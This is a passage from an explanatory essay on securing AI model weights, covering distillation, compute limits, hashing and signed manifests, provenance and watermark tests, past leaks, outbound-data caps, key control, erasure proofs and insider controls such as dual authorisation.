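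Distillation can supply part of a recipe, but not all of it. The agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes, but ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text that Meta used for Llama 3. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but enough to teach a model that already has general knowledge how to reason through a problem or use a programming tool. Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, similarly concludes in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

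A distiller gets examples of what the lab's training produced, and through them some of the benefit of its reward models and environments, but not the training code, filters, settings or record of failures. Request counts measure how much text a firm collected, but neither the labs nor the agencies can easily see how much the firm's model improved. The practical item to inventory is the log of outputs, because a lab can record what it sent and to which account, even though the student model will be on someone else's machines. The SL5 draft already lists outputs among the assets to protect.

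### Who has the compute

An obvious objection is that someone with a recipe still needs enough computing power to train the model. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train its largest Llama 3. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per accelerator, roughly what Meta achieved, that takes 26 million accelerator-hours, or 69 days on 16,000 accelerators. Someone with the complete recipe and only 16 accelerators would need 188 years. Chips are also much easier to count than ideas, because they come from a few manufacturers, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. A government that wants to know who could train a frontier model can learn more by counting chips than by looking for stolen documents.

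Recent events give some support to the view that know-how is worth fairly little without chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in certain overseas data centres. VOA reports that Z.AI's next flagship was already late, and that a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said losing all such access could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training in the near term, while limits on compute affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship releases. The evidence is thin, since it comes from unnamed sources and the pressures on distillation and compute arrived in the same few months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that a recipe is useful only to someone who can carry it out,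 but add that a thief without chips could sell it to someone who has them.

None of this applies to an insider who already controls the lab's own machines, because the lab has already bought the chips, found the building and hired the engineers. If a lab had 100,000 accelerators and a senior figure could assign 5,000 of them, repeating the Llama 3 run on those 5,000 would take about 220 days. With a private recipe that needs a third of the computing power, it would take about 73.

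Where the weights are poorly guarded, the recipe hardly matters, because someone who could retrain the model would copy the weights in minutes instead. The recipe begins to matter when a lab keeps its weights in a few locked enclaves, logs every load and has destroyed the variants that don't refuse requests. Copying would then set off alarms, but a new training run would produce a model that had never been in an enclave and had no parent in the records.

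A run of that size is at least conspicuous, because it occupies thousands of accelerators for months and other teams usually want them. Engineers also have to look after it, although Meta's run rarely needed much manual work. It is less certain that anyone would recognise what the run was. ByteDance's platform ran about 300 pre-training jobs a day, so one more with an ordinary name would stand out only by its size, and only to someone who could see the job records and was free to ask about them.

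A lab can list every large job that uses a recipe, even though it can't list every copy of the recipe. For each job, the lab would record the code version, the data, the person who approved it, the accelerator-hours and the resulting weights. An auditor could check the total accelerator-hours against the machines' electricity use. The people who assign the accelerators should not be able to edit this record, but in most companies they also decide who can edit it.

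## Checking the list: finding and recognising unrecorded copies

An inventory is not reliable until someone has checked it against the lab's machines. An auditor can confirm that each listed location holds the right item. She can also search the lab's devices for models that the list omits. If a suspicious model turns up elsewhere, such as on a public website or behind a competitor's API, she can test whether it came from one of the lab's own. Each of these checks needs different tools, and a lab could do the first perfectly while failing at the other two.

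### Confirming listed copies

To confirm a listed copy, the auditor calculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the inventory. SHA-256, a common hash function, reads the file 64 bytes at a time and scrambles each block into a running value of 256 bits:

sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ)

The last value is the hash. If one weight differs, the running value differs from that block onwards, and the scrambling is designed so that about half the bits of the final hash change. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a 2 TB file from 0.5 to 0.50390625, the next number in a common 16-bit format, also flips a single bit, and it changes the file's hash just as much.

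A matching hash is excellent evidence of a file's contents, but only if someone has just calculated it. A server that had lost the file could copy the correct hash from the inventory. The auditor can prevent this by sending a fresh random number, as in attestation, and asking for the hash of that number followed by the file. The server then has to read the whole file to answer, which takes about 33 minutes for 2 TB at a gigabyte a second. A correct answer shows only that the server can read the file, perhaps from another machine over the network. Somebody has to look in the rack to confirm that a particular disk is still there.

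### Signed manifests

Model signing adds a record of who vouches for the file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of its signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which a manifest lists every file in a model with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole manifest. The signer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

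A manifest stays small even for a very large model. A ByteDance checkpoint of nearly 27,000 files would need less than a megabyte of hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, points out that hashing each file separately lets a computer process many files at once and check only the ones it needs. Separate hashes would also let an auditor who found a single shard of a checkpoint match it to its manifest.

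Anyone who steals a signing key can sign altered models. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, reduces this risk by giving signers short-lived certificates tied to their identity. Its public service keeps an open log of signatures, which is awkward for a lab whose model is secret, but the OMS format also works with a private Sigstore service or a company's own keys.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. A second signature at release is still worthwhile. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, so that customers can detect tampering.

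Signing is much less useful for finding unrecorded copies, because a stolen copy passes the signature check as easily as the original. CoSAI lists detecting unauthorised distribution among the benefits of signing, but explains only that nobody else could publish a model and pass it off as the lab's. A thief usually doesn't want to do that, and can leave the signature behind because it is a separate file.

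### Lineage records and the missing step

Whoever makes a derivative can also sign it and state which model it came from and how they made it. A series of these statements forms a lineage record. A machine-learning bill of materials similarly lists the base model, datasets and software behind a model. CoSAI mentions SPDX, an international standard for software bills of materials, as one possible format for a model's manifest. In a blog post, Google (2023) proposed protecting models the way ordinary software is protected, with Sigstore and SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built.

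These records cover only the steps that somebody logged, and some omissions are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that a lab fine-tunes model A to make B, and then fine-tunes B to make C:

- If nobody logged B, the entry for C names a parent whose hash matches nothing in the inventory. An auditor can see the gap.
- If a researcher filled in the entry for C by hand and named A as its parent, the record looks complete, but it is wrong.
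- If nobody logged C, no other entry refers to it, so there is no gap to see.

The last case is the dangerous one because a variant that an insider makes for themselves has no recorded descendants. A plain duplicate of B also leaves no trace, since copying a file is not a step in making a model.

A signed statement can also be false. CoSAI accepts this and relies on users to stop trusting signers whose claims turn out false. That is reasonable between companies, but within a lab, a junior engineer can't easily reject statements signed by the head of research.

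### Searching the lab's own machines

The simplest search is to hash every file on every known device and compare the hashes with those in the inventory. A match in an unlisted location is an unrecorded duplicate. Files that match nothing are harder to classify, because they include ordinary data as well as any quantized or fine-tuned models. Someone has to inspect them for tables of weights, which is impossible if they are encrypted under an unknown key.

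Searching only for very large files would save time but miss too many copies. The files in one of ByteDance's large checkpoints would average about 200 MB, and adapters are small too. Many harmless files are also 200 MB or larger.

A full search of a big storage system is possible but slow. In the system that Meta used for Llama 3, each of the 7,500 servers held 32 TB. If every server read its own disks at a gigabyte a second, the search would take about nine hours, and people would keep creating, moving and deleting files during that time.

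Checking a random sample is faster but gives a weaker result. If a share *p* of the servers hold an unlisted copy, the chance that a sample of *n* servers includes none of them is roughly

(1 − p)ⁿ

With *n* = 300, the chance of finding no unlisted copy falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. An auditor who checks 300 of the 7,500 servers and finds nothing can be fairly confident that fewer than about 75 of them hold one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single unlisted copy, she would have to check 7,125 servers. Sampling can reveal sloppy record-keeping, but it is a poor way to find a single copy that someone has hidden.

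### Testing descent from the weights

When a hash fails to match, an auditor who has both files can compare the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a layer's intermediate values can be in any order without affecting the model's answers. Their order in a new model comes from its random starting weights. Fine-tuning normally preserves that order, so two models that share an ancestor have corresponding values in the same positions.

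The test takes the same table of weights from each model, with one row for each intermediate value. It pairs every row in one table with a row in the other so that the paired rows are as similar as possible. Then it measures how well the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of rows and dᵢ is the distance between the positions of row *i* and its partner. Suppose there are four rows. If each pairs with the row in the same position, all the distances are zero and r = 1. If rows 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with rows 3, 1, 4 and 2 instead, the squared distances add up to 10 and r = 0. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance. Real layers have thousands of rows, and the test combines the results from all the layers.

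The result is a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would agree at least this closely. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. The p-values for those pairs were around the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent, about 10⁻³⁰⁸. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from its ancestor, more than a third of the number used to train the ancestor.

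The auditor can choose the rate of false alarms. If she counts any p-value below 0.01 as a match, she will wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated models, or 100 in a search of 10,000. Related models had p-values so far below 0.01 that she could lower the limit to one in a billion and still miss almost none of them.

Deliberately reordering the intermediate values defeats this first test, so Zhu and colleagues developed another. Each layer of a Llama-type model calculates two sets of intermediate values and multiplies them together. Anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The second test pairs the rows for each set separately and checks whether the two pairings agree.

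The second test still worked after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, and on models that developers had pruned. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had become which layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, but across 141 unrelated pairs the results were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. When the researchers trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, one comparison gave 0.027. That would count as a match under the common 5% limit, so a stricter limit makes sense here too.

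The tests can find altered copies of weights, but by design they treat a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, because the student's weights started from a separate random initialisation. They treat a model retrained from a stolen recipe the same way. A lab might still regard the student and the retrained model as its own.

### Recognising a model by its answers

If the suspect model is behind someone else's API, the auditor can't see its weights and has to judge by its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this by asking multiple-choice questions and looking for mistakes that two models share. Shared correct answers are poor evidence of copying because good models tend to give the same ones.

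The method starts with 3,000 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and keeps those that the original model answers wrongly, confidently, and in the same way when the options are reordered. It also favours questions on which an unrelated model gives a different answer. The best 40 become the fingerprint. The suspect model then answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and its score is the share of these 160 answers that match the original model's choice.

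In one example, the original was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its instruction-tuned version made the same choice on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately trained Qwen model matched the original on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

The main experiment covered 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Of 770 pairs, 98 were related through fine-tuning, adapters, merging, quantization or distillation. With the threshold set to match 1% of unrelated pairs, the method detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). In a separate experiment with different system prompts, added documents and sampling settings, it detected 93.5%.

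Four older methods did much worse in the main experiment, where the best detected 19.4%. This was partly because many comparisons used plain prompts for the original model and chat formatting for the suspect. With plain prompts throughout, the best of the four reached 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for Stemma. One of the four, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), tests whether the suspect predicts the same next tokens as the original more often than unrelated models do. The comparison with unrelated models is necessary because no fixed level of agreement, such as 20%, is enough to show descent.

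A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for searching the whole internet. If a lab checked 10,000 outside models, and ten of them descended from its own, it would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 100 others. Zhang and colleagues warn that a match is not definitive proof and shouldn't be the only basis for an accusation. They also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test, and suggest private questions to make evasion harder.

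A lab with many versions would also want to know which one had escaped. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) covers a similar case, where a suspect model might descend from any of several candidates. For each prompt, it measures how far each candidate's output is from the suspect's. If the candidates were all equally close to the suspect, shuffling these distances among them would make no difference on average. A clear difference is evidence that some are closer than others.

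### Marking each copy

Fingerprints use features that a model already has, while a watermark is a pattern that the lab adds on purpose. The forensic watermark that Brown and colleagues tested slightly changes some of the weights to encode a 128-bit message giving when and where that copy originated.

A simple version hides one bit in *R* weights. The lab picks the weights and a secret list of plus and minus signs, and moves each weight by a small amount γ in the direction of its sign. To read the bit, it multiplies each of those weights by its sign and adds up the results. The changes reinforce one another and contribute Rγ. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about σ√R, where σ is their typical size. The signal is therefore stronger than the noise by a factor of

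Rγ / (σ√R) = γ√R / σ

Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, which makes this factor six. With 10,000 weights, each would move by only 6% of its typical size. Their full scheme adds an error-correcting code so the message can survive some damage.

Adding the mark to a layer took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. The researchers could still read the entire message without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, though that is a very short fine-tune. They marked only one layer and didn't test whether someone could remove the mark deliberately.

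Marking helps with an inventory because each marked copy has its own hash. Ten servers with differently marked copies would have ten distinguishable entries, and the lab could trace a stolen copy to the server it came from. The lab could not tell how many times someone had copied it. Marking also does nothing for unmarked copies already outside the lab.

The table shows which changed copies each method could recognise. "Untested" means that the studies above didn't report a test of that change.

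| What happened to the copy | Hash | Test on weights | Test on answers | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, even after 750 billion tokens | Usually | Yes, after 1.2 million tokens |
| Reordering of intermediate values | No | Yes, with the second test | Yes, since the answers stay the same | Untested |
| Removal of layers | No | Yes | Untested | Untested |
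| Distillation into a new model | No | No | Sometimes | No, since the weights are new |
| Retraining from the recipe | No | No | Untested | No, since the weights are new |

### How past leaks came to light

Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and planned to release the weights gradually to researchers and partners, who would have copies on their own machines. A week later the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who use the case to argue for tighter physical security at labs. The public post revealed the leak, though a list of recipients would have narrowed down the possible sources.

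The Mistral leak of January 2024 also came to light in public. A model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it resembled Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then acknowledged that it was an old Mistral model, which an employee of an early customer had leaked in quantized and watermarked form.

Because the copy was quantized, its hash would not have matched that of the original weights. A watermark could have identified the customer if each customer's copy had a different one. Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues later confirmed this from the weights. Their test gave a p-value about as small as computer arithmetic can represent for Miqu and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for two unrelated models of the same design.

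Both leaks became known because the files appeared in public, and there is no sign that an inventory helped. Two cases are limited evidence, and the sample is biased because the public would probably never hear about a missing copy that a lab discovered through its own records and quietly recovered.

No frontier lab appears to have confirmed a leak of secret weights in 2025 or 2026. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of the unreleased Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). After Fortune broke the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. Neither this leak nor the leak of Claude Code's source code a few days later involved weights.

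### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They got in through the systems of an outside company that worked for Anthropic. The group used a running model, and the reports don't describe anyone taking a copy of the weights. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity went beyond the outside company's systems.

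One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed where to find the model by using information about Anthropic's past practices, exposed in an earlier breach at the training company Mercor. The members had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but they had used it continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

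An inventory of weights could have been correct throughout. To catch the intruders, Anthropic or its contractor would have needed to check the accounts and request logs against a list of people allowed to use the model.

### What an auditor could sign

Suppose an auditor has checked the hypothetical lab with twelve files. She could sign a statement that on a given date all twelve were readable at their listed locations and had the right hashes. She could add that a search of the lab's 400 known servers found one unlisted duplicate and two encrypted files that nobody could open. If the lab had also sent her a suspicious model from a public website, she could report a p-value as evidence that it descends from the lab's 16-bit weights, or at least shares an ancestor with them.

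These findings cover only what she examined, so she could not sign a statement that no other copy exists. Failing to recognise a model elsewhere would not show that nobody had a copy.

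## Whether an inventory could be complete

An auditor who finds no unlisted copies would like to sign a statement that none exist. There is a short argument that she could never justify it by examining what the lab holds:

1. A complete inventory omits no item.
2. Copying a set of weights leaves the original unchanged, so no shortage appears.
3. Anything that can read the weights can copy them.
4. A well-encrypted copy looks like random data, so a search can't rule one out.
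5. Someone can make an equivalent model without copying any weights.

A lab can't discover that a file was stolen by counting its files, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Counting works for physical goods such as gold bars because stealing one removes it from the vault.

The argument seems sound, but it applies only to examining what a lab holds. A lab can also measure what leaves its network, control who can decrypt the weights, and record what its machines compute. These methods at least partly answer every premise except the first, which is a definition.

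### Copies that leave no shortage

Cryptographers met the same problem when they tried to prove deletion. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted file to a locked safe. Bob can prove that he has given up the contents of Alice's safe by returning it, provided he never had the key. Returning an encrypted file doesn't prove this, because he may have kept a copy. As *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains, a deletion certificate for ordinary data can convince Alice only that Bob has deleted one copy.

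Quantum information is different because, in general, nobody can copy a quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Alice stores random bits in particles, secretly choosing one of two encodings for each. The bits in the first encoding hide the message, and those in the second are a test. To delete the message, Bob measures every particle in the way that suits the second encoding and sends Alice the results. The measurement destroys the bits that hid the message. If he measured the particles the other way to keep the message, he would have to guess the test bits, and his chance of guessing 100 correctly is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

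This doesn't help with a model in use, because the scheme works only if Bob gets the key after he has produced his proof. If he has the key and the particles at the same time, he can read the message and still pass the test. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the result is ordinary data that it can copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a version in which the company storing the data needs quantum equipment but the customer doesn't. At best, a lab might one day use such a scheme for backups that the storage company can't decrypt.

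### Counting transfers instead of copies

A lab can't count copies it doesn't know about, but it can measure how much data leaves a building, and that measurement is correct whether or not the original is still in place. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, states that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

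The SL5 draft's cap on outbound data relies on this, but Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to each lab. Suppose that the limit is 1 megabyte (MB) per second. A 2 TB model would then take

2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. If someone could compress it to a sixteenth of its size, as Brown and colleagues reported for a far smaller model, the 125 GB file would take about 1.4 days.

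RAND proposes lower limits. It also advises labs to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, because 4-bit versions work well and part of a model might be dangerous on its own. The table shows how long it would take to transfer the two files out under each limit.

| Limit | 2 TB model | 125 GB version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second (illustrative) | 23 days | 1.4 days |
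| RAND level 3, for researchers running their own code: 1% of the weights' size per year | 100 years | 6 years |
| RAND level 4, for all network connections: 5% per year | 20 years | 15 months |
| RAND level 5, for everything that leaves an isolated network: 50 GB per month | 3.3 years | 2.5 months |

For a model of this size, the allowance is larger at level 5 than at level 4. But the level 5 allowance covers disks and paper as well as network traffic, and several people must approve each extraction.

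A running total of the bytes that have left since the weights first existed would support a stronger claim. As long as that total, *B*, is less than *S*, the size of the smallest useful version, no complete copy has left through the metered connections. This can be proved without a search. If *S* is 125 GB, however, traffic at 1 MB per second would exceed it in a day and a half. To keep *B* below *S* for a year, the whole site would have to average less than 4 kilobytes per second, or about 1,000 tokens of text per second.

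A company that sells access to its model couldn't work within that limit. A lab that uses its model internally might, especially if it compressed the outgoing text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having a weaker model write the full text, with the most capable model only answering its short questions. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it.

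Brown and colleagues also suggest limiting transfers between components inside a system. Those limits would be hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, which can send whole sets of weights between machines every few minutes.

The calculation assumes that data leave only through the metered connections. Someone who carries a 2 TB disk out of the building in ten minutes moves data at 3.3 GB per second, over 3,000 times the illustrative limit. Since the SL5 draft requires labs to use encrypted disks for large transfers, a lab would have to count those disks too. The data on them are safe only while the keys stay inside, and a 32-byte key would take almost no time to send out, even under the limit.

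The calculation also assumes that a thief can't change the limit. If the limit is a software setting, an administrator could raise it to 1 GB per second, which would cut the 23 days to 33 minutes. RAND's level 4 calls for limits in the hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables. An insider would then have to replace a cable, which other people might notice.

### Listing keys and devices

On an ordinary computer, a program that can read the weights can also copy them elsewhere. From level 3 upwards, RAND wants labs to prevent even authorised users from reading the weights directly, because direct reading "enables trivial copying". Carelessly restricted access can be just as bad, since a program that returns one chosen weight at a time will reveal the whole model if someone runs it often enough.

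An accelerator has to read the weights to run the model, but it doesn't have to output them. With confidential computing, a lab can keep the weights encrypted except inside devices that have proved which software they are running. All other copies are useless without a key, so the lab can inventory keys and devices, which make a shorter list, instead of every copy.

For the hypothetical lab with twelve files, the new list would contain two keys (one for each version of the weights), the server that issues them, the ten servers that may receive them, and the programs that may run on those ten servers. The list stays correct if someone copies a file onto a spare disk. The lab's record of copies could be badly out of date, but nobody could use an unrecorded copy without a key.

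This works only if no unencrypted copy, not even a forgotten checkpoint on an ordinary disk, has ever existed outside the approved devices. The arrangement must therefore include the training cluster from the first step and any machines that later quantize or fine-tune the weights.

Keys are also information, so the original argument applies to them. As with cryptographic erasure, the lab has to keep each key in hardware that never releases it.

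Many organisations deliberately weaken this protection in case something goes wrong. Experts told RAND that some people, such as operations or legal staff, may have emergency "break glass" access, sometimes to all the relevant keys. At level 5, RAND recommends an irrecoverable key policy, under which nobody has another way to retrieve a key or reach the data, so a lab that loses the key permanently loses the data.

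The policy removes a serious weakness, but it makes accidentally losing the key as permanent as deliberately deleting it. Keeping the key in two hardware modules would reduce that risk. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 1 in 10,000. A lab that had promised to preserve its models, as Anthropic has, might want more than two modules, but it would have to guard each one.

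Even if the encryption keys are perfectly secure, the weights are unencrypted inside the chip while the model runs, so a design flaw or physical attack could expose them. The people who approve software could approve a program that outputs the weights. Customers could still distil the model through its normal interface.

RAND's preferred solution at level 5 for models in production is a sealed hardware module that holds the weights and allows only inference and limited fine-tuning. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and was unsure whether a lab should be able to copy weights from one module to another. This would make it easier to add capacity but also create a way to copy the model.

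### Proving that a device holds nothing else

Good encryption produces data that nobody without the key can distinguish from random numbers. An auditor who finds an unexplained 2 TB file of this kind can't tell whether it is a model, an old backup or noise. If the key can be as long as the file, the contents don't determine which it is, because for any file *R* and any model *W* of the same length, XORing *R* with the key *K* = *R* ⊕ *W* produces *W*.

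The auditor doesn't have to identify the file if she can make the device overwrite it. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, showed how a small device, such as a sensor, can prove that it has overwritten everything:

1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire writable memory.
2. The device stores these data over whatever was there.
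3. The device sends them all back, and the verifier checks them.

The proof relies on the device's limited storage. If a device with room for *n* bits secretly keeps *m* bits of old data, it has only *n* − *m* bits left for the new data and must guess the rest. Its chance of returning all the new data correctly is at most 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million if it keeps 20 bits. The new data must be random because the device could compress anything predictable, such as a long row of zeros, and use the saved space to keep old data.

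To save time, the device can return a short hash instead. The hash depends on a key in the last bits that the verifier sends, so the device can't calculate it before receiving them.

Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that a small read-only memory holds the test program. They also assume that the device gets no help during the test, since otherwise it could store the random data on another machine and fetch it when needed. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols that don't need the last assumption. The verifier asks a series of quick questions and times the answers, and a distant helper can't reply fast enough.

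The later protocols don't guarantee the device has erased all its memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives the example of a verifier who asks a device with 8 kilobytes of memory 71 timed questions. If she accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the device cheats successfully, she can be sure it has erased 90% of its memory. The same percentage on a server with 32 TB of storage would leave 3.2 TB unverified, enough to hold a 2 TB model.

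Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small chips with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory, and the protocols took several seconds on slow devices. A server with 32 TB of storage would need about seven hours to receive the random data over a 10-gigabit link, and about as long to send it back. That is feasible, but the lab would first have to move everything it wanted to keep to another machine, and a hidden copy could go with it. Solid-state drives are also difficult to check because they can have more physical storage than advertised. The old drives that Wei and colleagues tested had at least 6% more, which on a 32 TB server would be 1.9 TB that the random data might never reach.

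These protocols are most useful for machines that should be empty, such as a server moving from a secret project to ordinary work. Filling the 141 GB of memory on one of its accelerators would take about two minutes. For disks, the researchers aimed to remove malicious software, so they did not try to defeat laboratory methods of recovering old data. Any test works only on known devices, because a verifier can't send random data to a hidden disk.

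### Training records as a second inventory

Someone can remake a model without accessing the original weights, so neither the bandwidth limit nor the key server would detect it, but the work might show up in a record of the lab's large training jobs.

A lab with 100,000 accelerators has 876 million accelerator-hours a year. It could list every job and check that the job hours and idle hours add up to that total. Repeating Meta's largest Llama 3 run would take about 26 million hours, or 3% of the year's total, so an unlisted repeat would leave an obvious gap.

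The check has to be quite precise. If the records leave 1% of the hours unexplained, the gap is 8.8 million hours, just enough for a recipe that needed only a third as much computing power. An insider could also list the job under a false description, and the hours would still add up. Rerunning part of the job could expose this, but only if the lab's training was reproducible and the auditor knew which jobs to choose.

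Smaller jobs are far below this threshold. Fine-tuning the same Llama 3 model on 10 million tokens takes about 17 accelerator-hours. Training an 8-billion-parameter student model on a trillion tokens takes about 33,000, or 0.004% of the annual total. But someone who fine-tunes a secret model needs its weights, so the key server should have a record of the job. The lab can also log the outputs used to train a student model. The two inventories are therefore more useful together, since one covers new models that take a lot of computing power and the other covers changes to existing models that take little.

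A lab's training records can support a claim that its inventory is complete for its own computers, but they don't cover models trained elsewhere. An outsider with the recipe could train the model on machines whose records the lab can't see, although few outsiders have enough machines to do it.

### Completeness within a perimeter

All these methods depend on knowing which devices and connections to watch. The perimeter is the set of known devices and connections within which a lab claims to account for every copy. An inventory is complete relative to that perimeter if, from a stated date onward, it records every usable copy on those devices and every transfer of weights out of them.

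The hypothetical lab might claim, "Since 1 March, no complete copy has left these 400 servers through their six outside connections, and only these ten servers can decrypt the weights." To support this, the lab would need a transfer count for the first part and control of the keys for the second. The claim doesn't cover copies that left before March. Copies on a cloud company's servers are also outside the perimeter unless the lab can inspect those servers' records.

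The list of devices and connections must also be complete, but that is much easier to check because the lab is counting physical objects instead of copies, which nobody can count directly. Servers take up space, use electricity and arrive with invoices, and a missing one leaves a gap in the rack. Small disks are the main exception because they fit in a pocket. RAND's level 5 calls for frequent inspections of everything inside the isolated network, for example weekly, partly to find unauthorised devices.

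### Who guards the registry

For a lab worried about insiders, the most serious objection may be that whoever administers the registry, the keys and the logs can also make exceptions. They could leave a server out of the search, approve an extra device, or raise the bandwidth limit for an evening. The records would still look correct because the same people write them.

A lab could split these duties so that different teams run the registry, the key server and the logs. A hidden copy would then leave a discrepancy between their records unless the teams cooperated. But very few people may understand these systems well enough to run them, and in an emergency they will be tempted to share access. The teams may also all report to the same executive, so splitting the duties doesn't provide what Davidson and colleagues wanted, which was security measures that hold against the most senior people.

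Dual authorization requires two people to approve each sensitive operation. Suppose that 20 people can authorise copies, RAND's maximum at level 3, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to make an illicit one. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%,

while the chance that at least two are willing is only about 1.7%. That is a big improvement for a simple rule, but it depends on independence. If one executive can put pressure on all 20 people, the second approval may add very little.

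Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, so that no single person has the whole key. One way is to hide a key *K* in the equation of a line:

f(x) = K + ax

where *a* is a random number. If *K* is 7 and *a* is 3, the lab gives three custodians the points f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find that it starts at 7. One point alone fits a line from any starting value. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing at all.) The custodians should combine their points inside a secure device, because on an ordinary computer anyone who controlled the machine could keep the result.

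The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on recommends rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. For level 4, RAND also suggests delaying changes to the software that handles the weights, for example by at least 24 hours, so that other people can see and block them.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change the record. Each entry's hash depends on its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator with full control could recalculate them all, so the lab should give the latest hash to an outsider every day. RAND's level 4 uses a one-way connection to send log entries to a separate network, where the hardware prevents anyone from editing them.

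Such a log is good evidence that nobody has altered the entries, but it doesn't show that they were true when written or that every event was recorded. The lab can expose some omissions by having each machine report at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, so that a machine that stops reporting leaves a gap. A machine running altered software could keep sending normal reports, so the lab still needs attestation.

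The chief executive can't dismiss outside auditors from their own firm or order them to change a finding, but the auditors depend on the lab for access and usually for payment. RAND's level 4 security rules would also bar third parties from accessing the weights or the protected area around them, so an auditor might have to work mainly from records that insiders had prepared. In the SL5 draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

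Auditors could learn more by testing the system than by reading about it. At level 3, RAND recommends giving outside testers employee credentials and access to the system's design and code to find out what an insider could do. At level 4, it also recommends running software inside the protected area that repeatedly attempts to copy itself and contact the internet, to check whether the isolation still works.

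An auditor could test the inventory in a similar way by hiding 50 harmless dummy models on the lab's servers. If the lab's search found 45, she could estimate that the search misses about 10% of unlisted copies. The estimate would be more reliable for forgotten copies than for those an insider had carefully hidden, and the test would be worthless if anyone warned the search team.

At level 4, RAND also wants employees to know how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. That option works even if the registry, keys or logs can't be trusted, but someone has to notice the exception and be willing to report their boss.
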